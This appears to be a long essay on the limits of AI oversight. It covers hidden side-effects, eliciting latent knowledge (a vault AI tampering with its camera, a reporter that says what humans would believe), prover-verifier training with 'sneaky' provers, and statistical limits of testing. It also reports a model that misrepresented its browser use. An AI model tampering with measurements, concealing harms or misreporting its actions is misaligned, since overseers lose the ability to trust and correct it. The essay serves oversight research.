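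Even if both assumptions hold, the penalty distorts what A does. Suppose, as Saunders does, that A can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. An essay on Shakespeare might accidentally repeat something from one of the many books about him, so A chooses the blog post even if the essay would be worth more. A also has a reason to prefer actions whose violations, if any, are especially hard to detect. Saunders suggests a partial fix in which B scales the penalty using a lower bound on the probability of detection, but B then has to find such a bound. If the set of hints is every string up to some length, some strings may also convince B that a safe action is forbidden.

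The scheme deters only violations that A can recognise. The simple scheduler, which has no data on sterilisation, would close the gaps whatever the penalty.

### Rewarding explanations

It seems more natural to ask A for the missing fact. A comment under the Arbital article explains that whether this works depends on the kind of fact. In the Sudoku example, A can show that its fragment is good by writing out the whole solution, and B can get A to do so by rewarding only fragments that come with one. In another Arbital example, some pictures of cats contain secret messages that B cannot detect. Someone who knows how a message is hidden can prove that it is there, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no message. The commenter asks how B can elicit the arguments against an action. The hospital has this kind of problem, because one sentence about instruments would show that the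 timetable is harmful, but no report of reasonable length could show that it harms nobody.

Christiano considered a reward that adds credit for explanation to B's evaluation of the action:

$$B + \lambda \cdot \text{Info}.$$

Info measures how much decision-relevant information the explanation gives B, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. According to Saunders in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, the difficulty arises when a good explanation lowers B's opinion of the action. The system then gains on Info but loses on B's evaluation, so the outcome depends on $\lambda$.

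The following figures for the capable scheduler are invented. As before, $B$ is 12 for the harmful timetable if the board doesn't know about the infections, and −18 if it does.

| Proposal | $B$ | Info | Reward at $\lambda = 1$ | Reward at $\lambda = 3$ | Reward at $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gaps, leave out the infections | 12 | 2 | **14** | 18 | 22 |
| Close the gaps, explain the infections | −18 | 8 | −10 | 6 | 22 |
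| Keep the gaps, cut waiting times a little, explain everything | 5 | 6 | 11 | **23** | 35 |
| One operation per theatre per day, explain everything | −10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | **40** |

When $\lambda$ is 1, the scheduler earns most by closing the gaps and not mentioning infections. When $\lambda$ is 5, it earns most with a timetable that is terrible for patients but very easy to explain. From 1.75 to 3.75, it earns most with the modest timetable, which is what the board would want.

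This range need not exist. If the modest timetable were harder to explain, with an Info score of 3 instead of 6, no value of $\lambda$ would select it, and the scheduler would switch from the timetable with the concealed harm straight to the useless one at $\lambda = 2.75$. Even when there is a good range, the board can't easily find it. To see that $\lambda = 1$ is too low, somebody has to know that the winning timetable causes infections, which the explanation was supposed to reveal.

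Having one system choose the timetable and rewarding a separate one for explaining it removes part of the problem, because the first system is then not rewarded for choosing an action merely because it is easy to write about. Christiano objects that the explainer may find A's computation as opaque as B does. In the oracle model, the explainer would have to recover $z$. This is trivial if a readable record of A's work includes $z$, but otherwise the explainer faces the same $2^{80}$ possibilities as B. Critics and debates, in which a second model looks for objections, can have the same limitation.

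B could also look at A's computation directly. Arbital accepts that this would give B all the information A has, but B would need to understand something about how A works inside, and a method for understanding one system design might not work for the next.

### Refusing whatever nobody understands

A cautious evaluator might give up on explanations and refuse any action that it doesn't understand, but it could then refuse useful actions too. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Christiano imagines an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and risk "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". An evaluator that followed this rule would at first have refused Krenn's entanglement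 design.

Refusing a design might only delay it, if better assistants could explain it a few years later. But by then the systems that propose designs would probably have improved too, and people would be refusing new designs for the same reason.

The rule is also harder to apply than it sounds, because every action has consequences that nobody has listed. If the hospital board refused every timetable with a consequence it hadn't considered, it would have to refuse them all, including the one already in use. If it refused only timetables with consequences it had noticed but couldn't understand, it would approve the harmful one, because the report doesn't mention the infections. Refusing what they don't understand therefore gives evaluators some protection against the comprehensibility problem but almost none against the explicitness problem.

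The way a machine finds a plan is a reason to apply this standard, which may seem unfair because people often carry out their own plans without foreseeing every consequence. A manager who draws up a timetable herself usually knows why it should reduce waiting times, and she didn't choose it because of a consequence she overlooked. A strong search may have selected its timetable because of that very consequence, even if she ran the search herself. An evaluator could sensibly ask, "Would I have approved this if I had thought of it myself?", but that question ignores this difference in how the plan was found.

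Demanding a causal explanation for everything would also be unreasonable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because patients could report whether the pain had gone. An evaluator can similarly accept a type of action because it has worked before, but then the evaluator again doesn't know what the record leaves out. Suppose a network administrator tries twenty defences against intruders and keeps the one followed by the fewest alarms. If one of them happens to disable the intrusion detector, the alarms will stop, and she will install that defence on every machine. This can happen with no adversary inside the system, and even though she followed the evidence, because her own action changed the detector that produced it.

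### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, build a whole scenario around this kind of failure. They imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera, many other sensors and a great many actuators (devices that act on the building, such as locks). The owners can watch the camera but don't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system does it for them:

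1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show next.
2. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search looks for the sequence of actions with the best predicted judgement, and the vault carries it out.

People can follow a simple sequence of actions themselves, but they can judge a complicated one only by the video, which can look perfect even when the diamond is gone. The actions might have replaced the diamond with a fake, or altered the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. Changing what a sensor reports, instead of the thing it is supposed to measure, is called measurement tampering. In the notation for estimated value, the predicted consequences $\hat C$ contain only what the camera will show, so the theft is in $C$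 but not in $\hat C$. A good enough search will find a way to fool the camera if that is easier than stopping the thief.

The owners could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but don't want to rely on it, because it may fail once the plans become sophisticated enough. They also think it would be bad if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. The owners could also decide not to use a system that chooses plans nobody can follow. But such systems may turn out to be very effective, in which case someone will probably deploy one anyway.

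Their preferred remedy uses information already inside the predictor. The predictor has correctly predicted that the camera will show a diamond that is no longer there, and it could hardly have done so without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. Information that a model uses internally but does not report is called latent knowledge. If people could ask the predictor "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a true answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. The question is also easy in that it concerns a plain physical fact and doesn't require anyone to decide what the system intends or whether it is lying.

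The vault's owners are in a more hopeful position than B in the oracle model, because they need only a yes or a no, while B needed a particular string, $z$, to expose the shortcut.

### Two reporters that pass the same training

The obvious way to get the answer is to train the system to give it. Christiano and colleagues suggest adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions in words. The reporter shares the part of the predictor's computation that infers what is happening. It is trained on scenes that people fully understand, such as those in which a weak AI system runs the vault and any attempt to tamper with the camera is clumsy and obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy scenes will also do so in hard ones.

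Two different reporters would do well in this training. One is the direct translator, which translates the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The other is the human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

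| Scene | Where the diamond is | Direct translator's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | On the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view of the camera | Gone | No | No |
| Theft behind an undetectable false image | Gone | No | Yes |

Training can include only scenes like those in the first two rows, because people would give the wrong answer in the third. Both reporters therefore get the same score, so the score doesn't determine which one training will produce. Labelling mistakes make this worse. If people mislabel 50 scenes out of 10,000, a perfect translator's answers differ from 50 labels, while a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches every label. Training would then favour the simulator, and a search that relied on the simulator's answers would again gain from fooling the camera.

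Christiano and colleagues structure their argument as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. A world counts if it is consistent and physically possible, however unlikely. Their test case assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables connected by probabilities, and they say that a real model will be much messier. The counterexample shows that training on easy questions does not guarantee an honest reporter, but it gives no estimate of how often the method would fail. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a trained reporter would translate honestly, since the predictor has already done most of the computation the reporter needs. They also consider richer training data and ways of steering training towards honest answers, and find counterexamples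 to those too. Only experiments can show which reporter a particular training method tends to produce.

Even an honest reporter would not fully solve the explicitness problem. It can't reveal consequences that the predictor has not computed, so it wouldn't help with the simple scheduler. It also answers only the questions it is asked. People responsible for a vault know to ask about the diamond, but the hospital board had no reason to ask how long used instruments would stand. The board could ask a very broad question, such as "Would we object to anything this timetable causes?", but answering that requires knowing what the board values as well as what will happen in the hospital. Christiano and colleagues suggest that truthful answers to quite narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very powerful system. But someone would still have to choose the questions,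 and a board with one afternoon could ask about waiting times, staffing and costs, receive true answers, and approve the timetable without learning about the instruments.

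## The comprehensibility problem: explanations the evaluator cannot follow

Suppose the hospital's scheduler has an honest reporter, and the board asks it for everything it has computed about the new timetable. The board receives the 40,000 rows, the infection forecast and the calculations behind the forecast. The board could still approve the timetable by mistake, because its members may not be able to follow this material.

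### Four obstacles

The simplest obstacle is length. Anyone on the board can understand a row that gives one tray's expected delay, but at five seconds a row, one person would need about 56 hours to read every row. More readers would help, as would a program that sorts the rows by delay, provided someone knows which column to sort by.

Adding readers barely helps when none of them has the concept an explanation depends on. The coefficient of 0.31 is a mild case of this problem, because an infection specialist already has the concept and could explain it to the board. But suppose the scheduler forecasts infections using its own quantity, which combines delays, staff movements and humidity in a way nobody has studied. It reports that the new timetable will raise this quantity from 0.2 to 0.7. No specialist could explain that to the board, because people have no concept that matches the quantity.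 Someone would first have to study cases with high and low values and work out what each group has in common.

A plan can also be hard to follow even if every part is familiar, because many causes interact and their joint effect has no short summary. Suppose the timetable makes 20 small changes, each harmless alone. These form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and infections might depend on many of them. If one group of three caused all the harm, the scheduler could explain it in a sentence. If the 30 points of harm came from 600 interactions worth 0.05 points each, a sentence describing a few of them would leave out nearly all of the harm. The scheduler could still report that infections will rise, but the board would have to trust the forecast because it couldn't check the reasons.

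Simplifying the report avoids these problems but may omit the part that matters. "Waiting times fall by 12% because the gaps between operations close" is true and easy to understand. But a writer who keeps only the facts that best explain the benefit will leave out the sterilisation delay, because it doesn't affect waiting times. A board that reads only the summary then faces the explicitness problem, even though the full report states the harm.

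### Checking 500 steps

In a simple model, the evaluator is more likely to make a mistake when the explanation is longer. Suppose an explanation has $n$ steps, and she judges each one correctly with probability $r$, independently of the others. The chance that she makes no mistake is $r^n$. With 500 steps, this is about 61% if she is 99.9% reliable on each step, but under 1% if she is 99% reliable.

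An evaluator can catch an error without judging every step correctly. If one of 500 steps is wrong and she judges each step with 99% reliability, she will catch the error 99% of the time. She will also misjudge about five of the sound steps, so nearly every sound explanation will look faulty until she rechecks it. A strong search makes the errors she misses more likely to be selected. If it generates 1,000 plans with one bad step each, she will miss the bad step in about ten, and a search that maximises her approval will tend to select from those ten. An argument can also be so tangled that its author can't locate the flaw, which researchers who study debate between AI systems call an obfuscated argument.

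Redundancy and modular structure change the figures a great deal:

| How the evaluator checks 500 steps | Chance that no mistake remains |
|---|---|
| One checker, 99.9% reliable per step | 61% |
| One checker, 99% reliable per step | 0.7% |
| Two checkers at 99%, with independent mistakes | 95% |
| Two checkers at 99%, where the second repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes | 61% |
| One checker at 99%, with 20 modules of 25 steps and a separate test of each module's result | 80% |

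The rows with two checkers assume that the checkers work out who is right whenever they disagree, so only steps that both misjudge matter. If their mistakes are independent, that is one step in 10,000. But people who trained in the same hospital probably find the same steps hard, and even a small overlap in their mistakes removes most of the gain.

The last row assumes that each module ends in a result the board can compare with something else, such as the number of trays the sterilisation room handles in an hour, and that this comparison catches 95% of the modules the checker misjudges. Modular structure also lets an evaluator skip modules that don't bear on her question. If only 40 of the 500 steps concern patient safety, one checker who is 99% accurate on each step has a 67% chance of judging all 40 correctly.

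This works only if the modules really are separate. Operating theatres and cleaning look like separate modules on paper, but the infections arise because a change to one alters the other, so an evaluator who skipped the cleaning module would miss the harm.

### Yampolskiy's two claims

These calculations cover only explanations that a person could follow with enough time and help. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that advanced systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions in a form people can understand, which he calls unexplainability. He also argues that no human could completely understand some of the fully accurate explanations, which he calls incomprehensibility.

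He illustrates unexplainability with a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a loan applicant. An explanation listing all hundred facts and the network's weights would be accurate but useless. Naming only the two most important facts would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

To turn this into a proof, Yampolskiy treats explanation as lossless compression. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits but only $2^N - 1$ shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten every string. Any such method can shorten fewer than 1 string in 500 by ten bits or more.

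The counting is correct, but it concerns all possible strings, nearly all of which look random. Timetables don't, because a rule such as "close every gap longer than ten minutes" might determine hundreds of entries. The argument therefore shows that some conceivable decisions have no short lossless explanation, but not that any real system makes such decisions. Yampolskiy considers a system that keeps to decisions it can explain, and advises against it because it would make worse decisions. Many evaluators would probably accept some loss in quality, since a slightly worse timetable that the board can check may be the better one to approve.

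The case for incomprehensibility starts from the idea that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision is correct. Proofs can indeed be too long for anyone to follow. Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He maps decisions onto statements about numbers and explanations onto proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. The theorem is sound, but the mapping is arbitrary, and he concedes that it need not preserve meaning. One could number the hospital's timetables so that the harmful one corresponded to an unprovable statement, and a sentence about unsterilised instruments would still explain the harm.

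The rest is argument by analogy. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from hears about a seed and an egg, not about DNA, and Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to have to simplify its explanations for adults in much the same way. He suggests that people couldn't understand any concept requiring an IQ above 250, as nobody has scored so high. This may be right, but IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how hard a concept is. Adults can also take notes, use computers and divide the work, which a five-year-old can't do. He also compares people with simple classes of machine that provably can't recognise certain languages, but grants that people would fail only in practice and not if they had unlimited time.

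He concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable, which goes further than any of these arguments. One of his own examples counts against the conclusion. A chess program can explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a strong player could check that.

A safety judgement often doesn't need the whole explanation. To find out whether a bank's network would have treated an applicant differently with another postcode, someone can change the postcode and run the network again without looking at its weights. The hospital board only has to know whether $U$ is above or below zero. If the benefit is 12 points and the board could establish that the harms total at most 8, it could approve the timetable without knowing what the harms were or how they would arise.

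The difficulty is in the phrase "all the harms together". The longest delay for any tray is a single number that might be enough to put an upper limit on infections from late sterilisation, but it doesn't limit any other harm. A partial explanation can settle a question that someone has thought to ask, but to rule out every other serious harm, the board would need to know which parts of the full explanation it can safely ignore.

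### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Missing concepts are an obstacle only as long as people can't learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four current or former world chess champions could learn concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

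The team treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a simple direction that was more strongly present throughout the preferred line. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because these did not seem new enough compared with human games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

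The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

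Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. People can follow this once they have seen the moves, but they find it harder to state what the puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully describe it either. The grandmasters seem to have learned at least some of the concepts without having words for them.

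Four people is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, though the team thinks this less likely with such experienced players. The study also selected only concepts that could be taught to a machine. A hospital board with an afternoon to understand a system's explanation would do much worse than these players, who are among the best alive and had plenty of time to study each position.

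This method has a further problem when used for oversight. A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero's results show that its moves are good. But a board that learned from the scheduler's choices in the same way would learn to agree with the scheduler, even if the scheduler gave too little weight to infections.

It is also unclear how often evaluators would need new concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts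 such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may be using concepts that people lack, or they may have discarded information that the network no longer needed to choose a move.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

Developers can also train the system to write more clearly, instead of teaching the evaluator. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They count a solution as legible if a reader can check it, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Part of Yampolskiy's argument does not apply to this definition, since a chess player can check a forced checkmate without knowing how the program found it.

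The team first rewarded a model only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. The reasoning traces that models write before answering can also become largely unintelligible.

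The team then trained two models in alternating rounds. A small verifier learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. A much larger prover earned reward for writing solutions that convinced the verifier, correct ones in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier also trained on these solutions, so it became harder to fool.

By the end of training, contractors could judge the model's helpful solutions about as well as those it wrote before training, and the model was considerably more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax and suggest that it may be avoidable. They trained the model to write readable working as it solved the problem, but a second model could perhaps rewrite the working after the first had found the answer.

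Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. The team can't rule out poor tuning as the reason, but a verifier may be too weak to check some work, even from a helpful prover. Contractors also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training continued, though this comes from a pilot study whose design the team considers flawed.

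All of this relied on an answer key, which let the team reward solutions for being correct as well as convincing. No such key exists for hospital timetables. If the board's verdicts replaced the key, the training would reward whatever convinced the board, whether or not the timetable was safe.

### Accepting proofs that nobody understands

People can check mathematical answers without an answer key, and in 2026 mathematics became a large test of how they handle machine-written arguments. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

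Errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. It withdrew the three after finding a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the two related ones. The withdrawals also illustrate a weakness of modular structure, because an error in a shared part can affect every result that relies on it.

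Correct papers can be hard to read too. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". OpenAI had people edit the paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, but nobody can quickly do that for hundreds of papers.

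Mathematicians can accept some of these results without understanding them, because OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computer is as reliable on step 500 as on step 1, so checking errors hardly accumulate as a proof gets longer. A person still has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind it, but these are often far shorter than the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a formalisation. For the others, people must rely on expert review, which typically takes months or years for a major result.

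People can also come to understand a proof later. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. The software company noze recounts in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a 19-page companion paper. OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the result has already inspired further work. A formal proof alone would not have given mathematicians that benefit, but they could safely wait for it, because a theorem does no harm while people are still trying to understand it.

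Unlike a proof, a hospital timetable requires the board to judge the method as well as the result. Any proof of a theorem gives an equally good reason to believe it, however inelegant the proof is, and its steps have no side-effects. A plan's side-effects are a large part of what the evaluator wants to know about. For example, one timetable can lead to several more deaths than another even though both cut waiting times by 12%.

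Mathematicians also agree on what a conjecture states before anyone tries to prove it, whereas the board has no agreed formal statement of "this timetable is acceptable". A proof would also depend on assumptions about the hospital that Lean can't check, such as that the cleaners follow the rota.

The board could still agree on some formal requirements, as engineers do in safety specifications. It might ask for a proof that no tray waits more than an hour before sterilisation, given the current rota and the capacity of the sterilisation room. The scheduler could not prove this for the harmful timetable, so the board would learn about the delay without reading 40,000 rows. But, as with any specification, someone would have to think of the requirement first.

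## What testing can and cannot show about values

Instead of relying on the reports, the hospital board could try the timetable in a few theatres and observe the outcome. Testing seems to avoid both problems, because nobody has to state the causal chain or explain it. This works well for cars. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, points out that a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real one, and that a fault the tests miss tends to lead to a handful of accidents and a recall.

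But the board also wants value assurance, which is justified confidence that the system will behave in accordance with what people value, including in situations the trial didn't cover. Suppose one scheduler gives weight to infections and another only to the figures the board looks at. While the sterilisation room has spare capacity, closing the gaps delays no instruments, so the two schedulers propose the same timetable. A trial in such a period can't distinguish them, however long it lasts.

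### Four conditions for finding a harm

A behavioural test consists of running the system and observing what it does. It reveals a harm only if all of these hold:

1. The situation that leads to the harm arises during the test.
2. The causal chain runs to its end before the test does.
3. Something measures the harm.
4. Someone recognises the measurement as a harm.

The invented timetable could fail any of them. If the trial runs in August, when the sterilisation room happens to have extra staff, instruments never wait long. If it lasts only four weeks, it ends before infections rise. Patients who fall ill at home may see their family doctor, whose records the hospital doesn't collect. And if the infections appear in the hospital's figures in November, someone may assume the season caused them.

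These failures are much more likely when nobody has foreseen the chain. A team that suspected infections would run the trial in a busy month, keep it going, phone the patients and compare the results with the sterilisation log. Otherwise, it would choose the month, length and measurements mainly to see whether waiting times fall. The explicitness problem therefore affects the design of the test as well as the report.

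Testers can fail to recognise undesired behaviour even when the evidence is on record. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this calculator hacking and describe it as the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they know of in ChatGPT conversations across several releases. They later ran an audit that would have found it before release, but OpenAI was not tracking that category of behaviour at the time.

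Testing each part of a system separately can also miss failures. In the hospital, the scheduler, the cleaners and the sterilisation room could each pass their own test and still cause a failure together. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that failures in complex systems often come from unanticipated interactions among components that are all working correctly. Engineers miss these interactions when they draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Jatho and colleagues, who drew a wider boundary. They analysed a machine learning system for monitoring prescription drugs together with the people and institutions around it, and found hazards that nobody had recognised.

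### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the situation does arise and the evaluators recognise every failure. They run $n$ independent trials and see none. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

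If a system completes $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. After 3,000 such trials, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. If people use it ten million times a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day.

The figure is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero, but evaluators can't assume it is zero just because they saw no instances. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a method for estimating how many records in a collection match a description. When a sample contains no match, the method likewise reports an upper bound, because an interval from zero to zero would imply more certainty than the sample supports. For small samples it uses 90% confidence, which lowers the 3 in the bound to about 2.3.

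Evaluators can also choose a tolerable failure rate first, then calculate how many trials without a failure they need. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact number for a tolerated rate $\varepsilon$ as $\log(0.05)/\log(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up. That is 299 trials for a rate of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. A system that fails once in 200 uses would get through 299 trials without a failure about 22% of the time, and passing it would not be a mistake because its failure rate is below 1 in 100.

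A test of 3,000 trials is excellent at finding some failures and almost useless for others:

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 trials show at least one failure | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost certain | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 10 |

Testing is also much better at refuting a claim of safety than at establishing one. A single failure disproves the claim that a system never fails. If a vendor claims a failure rate below one in a million, and the evaluators see one failure in 3,000 trials, then either the claim is wrong or an event with at most a 0.3% chance has occurred. The evaluators can draw this conclusion without understanding the system or having predicted the failure, provided they recognise it.

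Showing that a very dangerous system is safe by testing alone would take an impractical number of trials. Bloomfield and Rushby say that safety-critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone could show this only with about three billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial a second. Engineers who build such systems therefore combine tests with a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what its hazards are. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand machine learning systems that well.

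The bound also covers only the failures that evaluators would notice. If they notice one harmful failure in ten, 3,000 clean trials bound the rate of noticed failures at 1 in 1,000, but the rate of all harmful failures at only 1 in 100. If the harm appears after the trial has ended, or nobody would recognise it, the record will be clean whatever the failure rate and however many trials they run.

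### Detecting a small rise in infections

The 3/n bound applies when failures are unmistakable and a safe system has none. A hospital always has some infections after surgery, so the board has to detect a rise, which usually takes far more data.

Suppose 1 in 2,000 operations leads to a serious infection under the old timetable and 1 in 1,000 under the new one. The board compares $n$ operations under each timetable. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it uses a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With $p_1 = 0.0005$ and $p_2 = 0.001$, it needs about

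$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 47{,}000$$

operations in each arm. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The number is so large because infections are rare. Even 47,000 operations would lead to only about 24 infections under the old timetable and 47 under the new one. A hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year would have to use the new timetable for nearly five years.

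Wide deployment speeds up data collection and people's exposure to harm equally. Two hundred such hospitals could pool their records and reach 47,000 operations in nine days. But if infections take six weeks to show, the hospitals would operate on about 230,000 more patients before they had the figures, and about 115 of those patients would get an infection they would have avoided under the old timetable.

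Poor records make the trial harder still. If the hospital learns of only half the infections, it needs about 94,000 operations in each arm instead of 47,000. If it stops recording at discharge and the infections appear later, no number of operations is enough.

All of this assumes that the board knew to compare infections. A board that doesn't know what might go wrong could track 100 different outcomes, but with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it should expect about five alarms even if the timetable changes nothing. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%, it would have to apply a much stricter threshold to each outcome. Even if infections were among the outcomes tracked, the trial would then need about 112,000 operations in each arm, more than twice as many as if the board had known to look for infections.

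Large effects are far easier to detect. If the timetable raised the rate of serious infections from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100, a trial of roughly 1,000 operations in each arm would usually be enough to detect the increase, and the surgeons might well notice it before anyone analysed the data.

### When the conditions change

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and that they come from the same conditions as real use. Neither holds automatically.

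An evaluator who runs each of 30 prompts 100 times gets 3,000 outputs. But if failures depend mainly on the prompt, she has tested only about 30 cases, and the upper bound on the share of prompts that cause failures is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, would give a harmful answer to it about once in a million attempts, so even a hundred thousand tests of that wording would probably have found no harmful answers. When the request asked how xenophobic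 beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. This was the most harmful of the 25 versions, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording, but users of a popular system will try far more than 25.

Conditions can also change because the system changes them. The hospital's old infection records, for example, were collected when there were still gaps between operations. Similarly, testing randomly drawn plans gives little information about the plan a search ranks highest. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful plans in a million, a random sample of 3,000 would include a harmful plan only about a quarter of the time, while the top-scoring plan was harmful nine times in ten.

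Ordinary use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues tracked how often several of OpenAI's models misbehaved in real conversations. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between successive models. OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions in the same period, so the researchers can't say how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, a bound measured in one month may not hold in the next.

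### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Since few evaluators can run billions of trials, several groups have looked for ways to learn more from each one. A single output shows only whether a failure occurred, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so an evaluator can sometimes see that a failure nearly occurred.

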